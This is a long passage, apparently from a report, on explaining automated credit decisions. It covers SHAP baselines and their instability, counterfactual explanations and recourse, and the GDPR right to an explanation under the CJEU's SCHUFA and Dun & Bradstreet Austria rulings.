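People with long credit histories tend to be older, and people who are short of money tend to have both low savings and high card balances. If SHAP uses marginal averaging, it replaces features without regard to the others, so it can have the model score an unrealistic applicant, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Conditional averaging takes replacement values only from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are kept. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averaging, but because it is difficult to estimate, Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), notes that the two kinds of averaging agree only when this assumption holds.

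Merrick and Taly give the example of a removal company whose model recommends hiring every man and no women, regardless of strength. In the company's data, 90 per cent of applicants are men, and everyone who is good at lifting is a man. For a male applicant who lifts well, the model outputs 1, which is 0.1 above the average output of 0.9.

| | Contribution of being male | Contribution of lifting |
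|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With conditional averaging, lifting gets half the credit even though the model ignores it, because anyone who knows that this applicant lifts well can infer that he is a man, and therefore that the model will recommend him. These figures would badly mislead a woman trying to find out whether the company discriminates.

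Marginal averaging is clearly better for that purpose, but its reliance on impossible records is a weakness. The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Patel cites earlier work that describes the choice as "true to the model or true to the data", with neither option right for every question. For a refused applicant who wants to know what the lender's model used, being true to the model seems the better aim.

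When a lender retrains its model, the ranking of related features can also change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data with different random starting points. Two nearly interchangeable measurements, the perimeter and the area of the largest cells, swapped places in the SHAP ranking up to 48 per cent of the time, about as often as they would by chance, although each ranking was faithful to its own model. Credit features are seldom this similar, but some are close enough that a letter might name "high balances" before a routine retraining and "high card use" after it.

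### Running the same calculation twice

Sampling also adds random error. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of bicycle rentals by comparing it with 100 randomly selected hours. The hour of the day appeared to lower the forecast by 10 rentals, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −36 to +15. Using all the test data narrowed the interval to between 0 and +5, so the direction of the original estimate was probably wrong. Averaging also hid the hour's importance, which more data could not fix. The hour was the most important feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, but it raised the forecast in some and lowered it in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

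The most detailed recent measurements come from Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They ran SHAP five times for each person, with the same trained model but a different selection of 100 baseline records each time, and compared every pair of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a widely used set of borrower data, the top factor differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons for one kind of neural network. Selecting the baseline records more carefully reduced this to 32.0 per cent. On two smaller datasets, one of them German credit data, the usual top factor ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. So the main reason given to a refused applicant may depend heavily on chance or hardly at all, and nobody can tell which without repeating the calculation. The model's confidence isn't a reliable guide, since some very confident predictions also had unstable explanations.

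The attributions changed little in size, and Hwang and colleagues think the rankings changed because several factors were nearly tied. An engineer could reasonably ignore such small differences, but they matter in a letter that lists only the top two factors.

A lender could make its letters repeatable by always using the same random selection, but this would hide the variation without making the attributions more accurate. Summarising the baseline data as a small number of typical records has a similar drawback. Hwang and colleagues found that it made repeated runs agree much better, but on the Give Me Some Credit data the top three factors differed markedly from those calculated with the full training data in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Repeating the calculation and reporting only the reasons that keep appearing would be more honest, though it takes more computing time.

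### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) drew wide attention to the differences between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described seeing bankruptcy contribute towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

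Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, possibly because those records had 20 features instead of seven. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP produced very similar rankings for photographs. Sampling error can't account for much of the disagreement, because the researchers calculated the Shapley values for the defendants exactly and used enough samples for the other methods' results to stabilize.

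Practitioners had no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate online study, 14 participants said they had faced this problem in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as how recent a method was or how easy it was to use, and 36 per cent gave no method. Only 14 per cent suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In the invented formula, the gradient for income is +40 per thousand euros for everybody, while this applicant's Shapley value for income is −20 when the baseline is the average applicant. Both numbers are right despite their opposite signs, because more income would raise the score but the applicant has less income than average. An engineer may know this, but an applicant who received the two numbers from two lenders would think one number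 was wrong.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank the factors in a credit-risk model by overall importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but put them in noticeably different orders. LIME's top factor, owning one's home outright, ranked eleventh with SHAP. These rankings are for the whole model, and the methods might agree more or less on individual refusals.

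Patel's results are more reassuring about rankings. Patel trained a model to predict which Americans in a 1994 census extract earned more than 50,000 dollars, then replaced each person's exact age in the input with the midpoint of an age band, leaving the model unchanged. With Kernel SHAP, the contribution of age changed by more than the method's ordinary random variation in all six versions of the test. Depending on the version, between 45 and 94 per cent of people had a large change in their SHAP attribution while the model still put them in the same income group. The order of the factors barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. A letter naming the top three factors would therefore usually have stayed the same, but any contribution figures printed in it would usually have changed. With LIME, the change in age's contribution exceeded random variation in only two of the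 six versions, partly because LIME's results varied more from one run to the next.

### Choosing the baseline for a purpose

Merrick and Taly, who defend Shapley values, have a good answer to part of this. They argue that an attribution is always a comparison, and that the ambiguity comes from leaving the comparison unstated. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. A student who gets a B+ wants to know how the essay differed from those that got an A−, not from every essay in the class. Similarly, a refused borrower should ask why the model scored them worse than the people it accepted. The choice of question determines the baseline, so the different columns in the loan example answer different questions.

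*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) applies this to an applicant called Ruth, comparing her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about double their average, counted against her, while the amount helped her slightly even though it was larger than most of theirs. If she can't afford a shorter loan, she can compare herself instead with successful applicants who had longer loans. This would be useful to a real applicant, but refused applicants normally can't choose the comparison or repeat the calculation.

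Even when the purpose of an explanation is stated, more than one comparison group can fit it. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had recently missed payments and was using 53 per cent of the available card credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, missed payments were the largest factor. Card use came first when the comparison was with people who had narrowly passed and had files more like the applicant's, because they had similar payment problems but used only 27 per cent of their credit on average. Both groups fit the question "why was I refused when others narrowly passed?", and the Shapley rule does not determine which one to use.

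Choosing a baseline that suits the purpose of the explanation removes much of the ambiguity, particularly the odd results of comparing a person with zeros or with other refused applicants. The lender still has to decide how similar the comparison group should be, how to treat related features and how many samples to take. It should decide these before it sees the case, because otherwise it could pick the comparison that produced the most convenient reasons. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, so that readers know the assumptions behind them. A letter is too short for all ten items, but it could easily include the phrase "compared with applicants who narrowly passed".

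### What an attribution means

The −40 for card use is measured against the average applicant, whose score is 90 points higher than the refused applicant's. SHAP switches the features from the average applicant's values to the refused applicant's, one at a time. Switching card use from 40 to 60 per cent lowers the score from the lender's formula by 40 points, averaged over all the orders of switching. This figure applies only to one model, one applicant and one baseline. Other applicants can't use it to work out how the model will treat them. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that, for sufficiently complex models, even exact SHAP values may provide no information about this.

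Google Cloud's warning that attributions don't reveal relationships in the world also applies to causes. High card use might cause missed payments by leaving a household with large bills, or a lost job might cause both. The attribution would be the same either way, because SHAP only measures how the model's output changes when a number in the record changes. A large attribution also doesn't prove that the fact gave the lender much information about the risk. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that once a lender knows about someone's missed payments and recent credit applications, card use may add little further information about default, even if the model takes off many points for it.

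Finally, an attribution does not show how much an applicant must change to be approved. An applicant who reads that card use was the main reason might sensibly reduce it to the average of 40 per cent. The score would rise by the 40 points in the attribution, to 550, and the lender would refuse again. With everything else unchanged, the applicant would need to reduce card use to 35 per cent, a figure that appears in neither column of the comparison.

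## What can a person learn from being told what would have changed the outcome?

In the loan example, the lender would have approved the applicant if their card use had been 35 per cent instead of 60. This is a counterfactual explanation. Unlike an attribution, it takes the lender's threshold into account, because it concerns the decision and not just the score. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) emphasises this difference.

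In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give counterfactual explanations for all kinds of automated decisions, including favourable ones. In their example, a person who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their circumstances to get a better one next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's inner workings, which few people could follow. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested giving people this kind of information.

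### The search for the nearest approved applicant

To find a counterfactual, software looks for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired output. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the real applicant's record and x′ is the imaginary one.
- f is the model and y′ is the desired output, such as a score of 560.
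- d is the distance between the two records.
- λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the desired output. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The search can stop at an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the closest result. They use the same optimisation software that trains neural networks. This software needs a model whose output changes smoothly, so a lender that uses decision trees would need a different kind of search.

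The distance needs a common scale, because a year of credit history and a euro of income are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on factor k. The software finds the factor's median value, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A change then counts as small if people vary a lot on that factor.

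### Three ways to gain 50 points

The refused applicant scored 510 and needed 560. Suppose the median absolute deviation among the lender's customers is 25 percentage points for card use, 1,000 euros for monthly income and 5 years for credit history. A second lender uses the same formula, but its customers vary more in age, so its median absolute deviation for credit history is 12.5 years.

| Change that brings the score to 560 | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
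|---|---|---|
| Card use from 60 to 35 per cent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Monthly income from 3,000 to 4,250 euros | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Credit history from 2 to 12 years | 2.0 | 0.8 |

All three statements are true at both lenders. But if the software reports only the nearest counterfactual, the first lender's applicant would get the advice to reduce card use, and the second lender's applicant would get the advice to come back in ten years. The second answer is useless to someone who needs a loan now, and it ranked as nearest only because of how much the lender's other customers differ from one another.

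Which change counts as nearest also depends on how the distance formula combines several changes. The applicant could also reach 560 by reducing card use to 45 per cent and earning 500 euros more. With the formula above, this combination has a distance of 1.1 at the first lender, so reducing card use alone is still nearer. With ordinary straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them, the combination has a distance of about 0.78 and is nearer. Wachter and colleagues prefer their formula partly because it tends to produce answers that change only a few factors, which are easier to understand. An applicant might still find two moderate changes easier to make than one large one.

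Wachter and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the distance measure, using a model that predicts law students' grades. For a student with a previous grade average of 2.7, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. Unscaled distances gave an answer that included an impossible grade average of 8.4. Their preferred distance measure left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

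Real search methods also differ in the counterfactuals they produce. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can produce significantly different ones. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that switching between methods could bring every feature in one Australian credit applicant's record into the explanation. A lender could therefore choose the method that gives the explanation it prefers.

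### Understanding and contesting the decision

Suppose, as before, that the applicant's true card use is 30 per cent and the lender's figure is out of date. If the refusal letter gave the recorded figure of 60 per cent and the required 35 per cent, the applicant could spot the error at once and contest the decision. A letter that mentioned only the higher income needed for approval would be just as accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing about the wrong figure and might spend a year looking for a better-paid job.

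Wachter and colleagues see checking for errors as an important use of counterfactuals. They argue that EU data protection law, which lets people correct inaccurate data, does not require organisations to say which data mattered to a decision, so a person may have to check everything. A counterfactual reduces this work only if the wrong figure is among the factors it changes. Several counterfactuals are more likely to include that figure, so they are worth offering even to someone who doesn't plan to change anything.

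Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination, but they cannot rule it out. In the law-school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students with below-average predictions included a change of race to white, which showed that the model used race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same model made their predictions.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how a lender could exploit this. In their example, Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her she needed 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. Bob never tells her that her first application would also have succeeded if she had been a man. He had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should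 have given her that explanation instead.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another ranks higher under the organisation's own criterion. The organisation can also choose the criterion afterwards. In a second example, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender, but under a reasonable-looking measure of distance, the nearest one leaves gender unchanged. The lender can then truthfully say that it reported the nearest counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues find that even auditors with full access to the procedure often have trouble detecting such choices, so an applicant with only one letter is very unlikely to notice them.

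### From counterfactual to recourse

A counterfactual is a fact about the model, and it may not give the person recourse, meaning something they can do to change the outcome. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions that people make when they treat counterfactuals as recourse. Its argument also covers the lists of reasons that US lenders send to refused applicants.

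A single action, such as changing jobs, paying off debts or waiting, can affect several factors at once. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job has more income but starts again at zero on length of employment, and the lender may refuse again. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested. Similarly, in the loan example, two years of waiting adds 10 points for a longer credit history, so card use of 40 per cent would be enough. Other actions backfire. Someone who owes 1,800 euros on cards with a total limit of 3,000 is using 60 per cent, and cancelling an unused card with a limit of 1,000 euros would raise that to 90 per cent.

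Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave such connections out of their method, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also point out that errors in a file can reasonably be treated as independent. That argument is good when the aim is to find a wrong entry, but much weaker when the person wants advice.

**The data determine which changes count as equal.** One lender's data may equate a year on the job with 5,000 dollars of annual income, while a competitor's data equate it with 10,000. Neither figure measures how much money, effort or time a particular applicant would need to make the change. Barocas and colleagues consider that the more sensible scale, but it varies from person to person.

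Being told what would have changed a decision can leave out how that change would affect the rest of a person's life. A loan applicant who could move to a job with better health insurance would be unwise to stay put just to lengthen their employment record. A higher income may be worth pursuing even if it is not the quickest way to get the loan, because it also helps in other parts of life.

An explanation of what would have changed the outcome can mislead if the model later changes, if raising a factor doesn't always push the result in the same direction, or if the decision is more than a yes or no. For example, a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target could be refused again. Lenders also set interest rates, so someone who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a cheaper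 one would have required different changes.

Software can handle some of these problems if the lender specifies which changes are possible. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes rules such as "age cannot change" and "if account history grows by a year, so does age". The software then tries the possible changes to each factor and calculates what share of them would lead to approval. In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1. Paying off one loan or all three would work but paying off two would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3.

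Cheon and colleagues also applied the method to a refusal by a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data. Each of SHAP's four highest-ranked factors was either impossible for the person to change or insufficient on its own to reverse the refusal. Two other factors, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have reversed it. They call the SHAP list "reasons without recourse".

Some people have no recourse. In another of their examples, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a lender could withhold explanations in such cases and alert developers or regulators. Barocas and colleagues give a strong reason to tell the applicant as well, because people refused for reasons beyond their control may have the greatest need to know this so they can challenge the decision.

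### Advice that expires

Most recourse takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models. Suppose the applicant reduces card use to 35 per cent, but the lender's updated formula takes off 2.1 points per percentage point instead of 2. The new score is 556.5, and the lender refuses again. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it only just reaches the threshold.

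*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) was the first study of how model updates prompted by changing data affect this kind of advice. The most thorough recent test is Kostrzewa and Zięba's *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026). They trained neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals with several methods, and checked each counterfactual against 200 altered versions of the network. The alterations included retraining on different samples of the data, adding new data and changing the network's design. The results below are for HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit.

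| Method | Counterfactuals still valid after a model change | Average size of the change requested |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Copying the most similar approved case | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS, designed to withstand small changes to the network | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| RobX, standard setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

An applicant who followed the original method's advice exactly would therefore have had roughly an even chance of success after an update. On the other three datasets, between 58.6 and 67.8 per cent of the method's counterfactuals remained valid. Even the most disruptive kind of update, retraining on a resampled version of the data, changed only 4.9 per cent of the network's decisions on average across the four datasets.

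RobX moves the counterfactual to a region where the model's output is high and stable, so its advice lasts but requires two to three times as much change from the applicant. The APΔS result suggests that durable advice need not always require larger changes, since its counterfactuals on the credit data were both nearer and far more durable than the original method's. But APΔS is not dependable. On a breast cancer dataset, only 58.5 per cent of its counterfactuals survived, and for nearly 10 per cent of cases it found none within the time limit. All these figures come from simulated updates. No applicants reapplied, and the test did not exclude impossible changes or consider how long the possible ones would take.

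Another option is to update the advice whenever the model changes. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* with artificial data that changed gradually, and more than 99 per cent of the updated counterfactuals were valid at the end. But a person who has spent six months paying off a card to meet the old target may find a letter with a new one little better than another refusal.

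Advice can fail even if the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that trends such as inflation can undo the effect of an action before the person reapplies. Where places are limited, as in hiring, the outcome also depends on other applicants. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a reapplicant who follows the advice but loses the place to a stronger newcomer.

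### What the deployer has to lose

Deployers have reasons to keep counterfactuals few and vague, including secrecy. Suppose the invented lender puts all three routes in its letter and the reader knows the score is a simple sum of these factors. The reader can work out that 25 percentage points of card use, 1,250 euros of monthly income and ten years of history each change the score by the same amount. Together with the applicant's own figures, this is enough to predict the lender's decision on anyone. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) treats the copying of such formulas as a risk to the model owner's intellectual property.

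More complicated models take more work to copy. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, reports that after 1,000 counterfactual queries, a copy of a model trained on census data agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time. Several diverse counterfactuals per query made copying easier. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that optimal counterfactuals also allow efficient copying of decision trees and collections of them, which lenders commonly use.

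These results are a good reason to limit the number of queries, but not to refuse an applicant two or three options, at least when the model is complicated, because an ordinary applicant receives only one letter. If the model is a simple scorecard, someone may be able to work out the formula from a single letter, but SCHUFA has published its formula and still sells scores.

The other worry is gaming, where people improve their figures without becoming better risks. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours software engineers with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A rejected applicant could study for a master's degree, which would improve their skills, or use a tool that generates GitHub activity. If many people choose the tool, GitHub activity stops predicting ability, and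 the next version of the model may ignore it.

Bad advice harms applicants as well as the employer. König and colleagues simulated this with college admissions data, making it easier to change a sign of ability than to improve the ability itself. After the college refitted its model, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, but did not fall among those who had received advice that improved their real qualifications. They conclude that organisations should recommend only changes that improve real qualifications. To do this, a lender would need to know what causes people to repay, which is harder than predicting who will. It would also need to keep giving the other counterfactuals to people who want to check their data, since any factor could be recorded wrongly.

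### Several options, or a promise

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving each person several substantially different counterfactuals. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reviews methods for producing such sets and presents them as a way to serve needs that the organisation cannot observe. The invented applicant, for example, may know of a coming pay rise or a relative who could help clear the card debt. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could tailor its advice this closely only by collecting data on applicants' health, family and plans, which would invade their privacy. Letting applicants choose among several counterfactuals avoids this data collection, although the lender still decides which ones they see.

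Barocas and colleagues want organisations at least to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one a lawyer owes a client, and studying which routes to approval worked for earlier applicants.

None of this helps if the model changes while the applicant is following the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise approval to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period, or keep a copy of the old model to assess that person's next application. Methods like RobX deal with the model's instability by asking the applicant for a larger change, whereas a promise puts the risk on the lender, which must sometimes approve a loan that its newer model would refuse. The lender seems better placed to carry that risk, since it decides when to retrain and can keep the period short.

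Such a promise would need conditions, because a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. No lender would want to approve someone who had paid off a card but lost their job. In its letter to the invented applicant, the lender could promise approval if card use is at most 35 per cent in six months' time and monthly income is still at least 3,000 euros. Barocas and colleagues warn that people who are told only what to change can ruin their chances by altering something else they didn't know mattered, and stating the income condition would also address this problem.

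## What are people legally entitled to be told?

Whether the invented lender has to tell a refused applicant anything about its model depends on where the applicant lives and, in the EU, on how far the lender left the decision to software. Three EU laws overlap here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, the rules in a directive on consumer credit took effect on 20 November 2026, and the relevant parts of the AI Act have barely begun to apply. Colorado and California will have their own rules from January 2027.

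### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A lender is the controller of its application files, and a credit bureau of the records behind its scores.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

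Under Article 15, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the controller makes decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. The controller normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complicated. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information without being asked when it obtains the data, but at that stage it can only describe the procedure in general because it has not yet made a decision.

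The right to an explanation depends largely on whether the decision was "solely" automated. If a member of the lender's staff reads the whole file, genuinely weighs the score of 510 against everything else and then refuses the loan, the applicant can still get a copy of the file, including the recorded card use of 60 per cent. But Article 15(1)(h) probably does not entitle them to be told how the model produced the score. It requires an explanation "at least" for solely automated decisions, so a lender may explain other decisions too but is not clearly obliged to.

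Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in the preamble, and the preamble is not binding on its own. Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) have settled most of that argument.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

The first case began when a lender in Germany refused credit to an applicant, OQ, because of a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. According to the law firm William Fry, OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and asked it to erase some allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA provided the score and a broad outline of its method, but not the individual factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also maintained that its customers made the decisions.

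Had that argument succeeded, OQ would have been left without an explanation. The bureau knew how the score worked but would not have had to explain it, because it had not made the decision. The lender had made the decision but could not explain a score it had bought.

The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court ruled that a bureau that calculates someone's probability of paying is itself making an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that probability when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. OQ could therefore ask the bureau, which knew the answer, for an explanation. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated the article as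 a prohibition in principle, so an organisation needs one of the three permitted grounds even if nobody objects. The Court left a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

"Draws strongly" is a matter of degree, and a refused applicant cannot easily tell how much weight the bank gave the score. If the bank treated it as one consideration among several, the ruling may not cover the bureau. The applicant could then again be unable to get an explanation from either company.

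### A ten-euro phone contract

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a much smaller transaction. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer, CK, that would have cost 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found CK's finances insufficient. CK then asked for an explanation.

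The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose more. It had already given CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at the score, and that D&B had infringed the GDPR.

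That decision became final, but D&B provided nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought D&B had already done enough. CK then took the matter to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B should disclose. The expert's minimum list was demanding:

- the personal data D&B had processed for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
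- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value D&B had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also thought D&B should give CK a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own score, so that CK could check all this.

The information D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but according to the assessment the phone company received, CK could not afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU whether an explanation has to be detailed enough for the recipient to check whether it is true, and what should happen if this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in CK's favour.

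### What counts as meaningful information

The translations of the GDPR differ on the word "meaningful". The Dutch word suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian relevant and the Spanish significant, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court held that these senses complement each other. It also reasoned that people can't properly comment on a decision or contest it, as Article 22 entitles them to, if they don't know the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

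The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the organisation used. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse for not explaining.

The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The letter imagined earlier, which gave the applicant's short time in their job as a reason although the formula had no such factor, would fail this test however convincing it sounded. Microsoft's method for tabular data is harder to judge because it explains a second model trained to imitate the first. The principles it describes are those of the imitation, so it seems acceptable only where the two models agree closely. The Court didn't discuss explanation software or how to measure faithfulness, so a national court applying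 this test to SHAP attributions would find little guidance in the judgment.

The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The raw response from an explanation API would presumably fail for the same reason, since it contains unlabelled decimals and no baseline. A simple formula might pass, because the Court objected to complexity. SCHUFA's points table for twelve criteria is at least much closer to what the Court described than D&B's remark about equal weighting.

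The Court also suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier. The invented lender could do this in two sentences: "We refused your application because our records show that you use 60 per cent of your credit limit. With the same income and credit history, we would have approved it at 35 per cent or less."

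The Court only suggested this, though, and left the assessment to the national court. It did not require every organisation to give counterfactuals or guarantee that one will always be enough. It also set no rule for choosing among the many true counterfactuals, so telling an applicant to reapply in ten years might be as acceptable as telling them to reduce their card use.

A counterfactual about a single factor also doesn't show which other data the lender used, and the usual short list of reasons has the same problem. The invented lender's letter, which listed card use and credit history but not income, may not meet the judgment's requirements, because the applicant can't tell that income played a part. One more sentence listing all three factors and their recorded values would fix this.

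The recorded values also matter because the Court assigned the parts of CK's complaint to different rights. The general right of access in Article 15 covers the data themselves, so people can use it to check whether the data about them are correct. If D&B had withheld the credit profile it actually sent to the phone company, CK could obtain that profile under the same right, because a score a company generates about someone is also that person's data. Article 15(1)(h) covers the explanation of why this profile differed so much from the one D&B had shown CK. A refused applicant should therefore ask for the data, the score the decision-maker received and the explanation at the same time.

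The Court didn't adopt the expert's list or grant a separate right to proof that an explanation is accurate. An organisation must explain what it actually did, but the recipient may have to trust the explanation without proof.

### Who decides on trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. According to the GDPR's preamble, a person's access to their data should not harm others' trade secrets, but protecting those secrets should not mean giving the person no information at all.

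In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that if a controller believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or a third party's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the controller, then weighs the interests in that case and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a member state can't fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

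This is a real gain for affected people, because a company can no longer settle the matter just by claiming trade secrecy. But the judgment doesn't specify when the company has to hand the information over. Someone who receives a letter citing trade secrecy will probably have to complain or sue before anybody examines the claim. Even then, the authority may inspect the formula without showing it to the person.

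The conflict is often smaller than companies suggest, because the Court does not require them to disclose the whole algorithm. It is greatest for simple scorecards like the invented lender's, where a few counterfactuals can reveal the formula.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposed Article 22 would set out when automated decisions are permitted, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

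The member states seem to have been reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that their first compromise text, an early draft, appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes this position as weakening data protection overall. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's data protection and privacy rules, according to the count in *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb.

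The GDPR changes were still a proposal in mid-November, so the present Article 22 remains in force. Article 15(1)(h) depends on Article 22 for its trigger, so a change to Article 22 could alter who gets an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The proposal could also weaken access requests. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a page collecting the news site netzpolitik.org's coverage, reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

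### The Consumer Credit Directive

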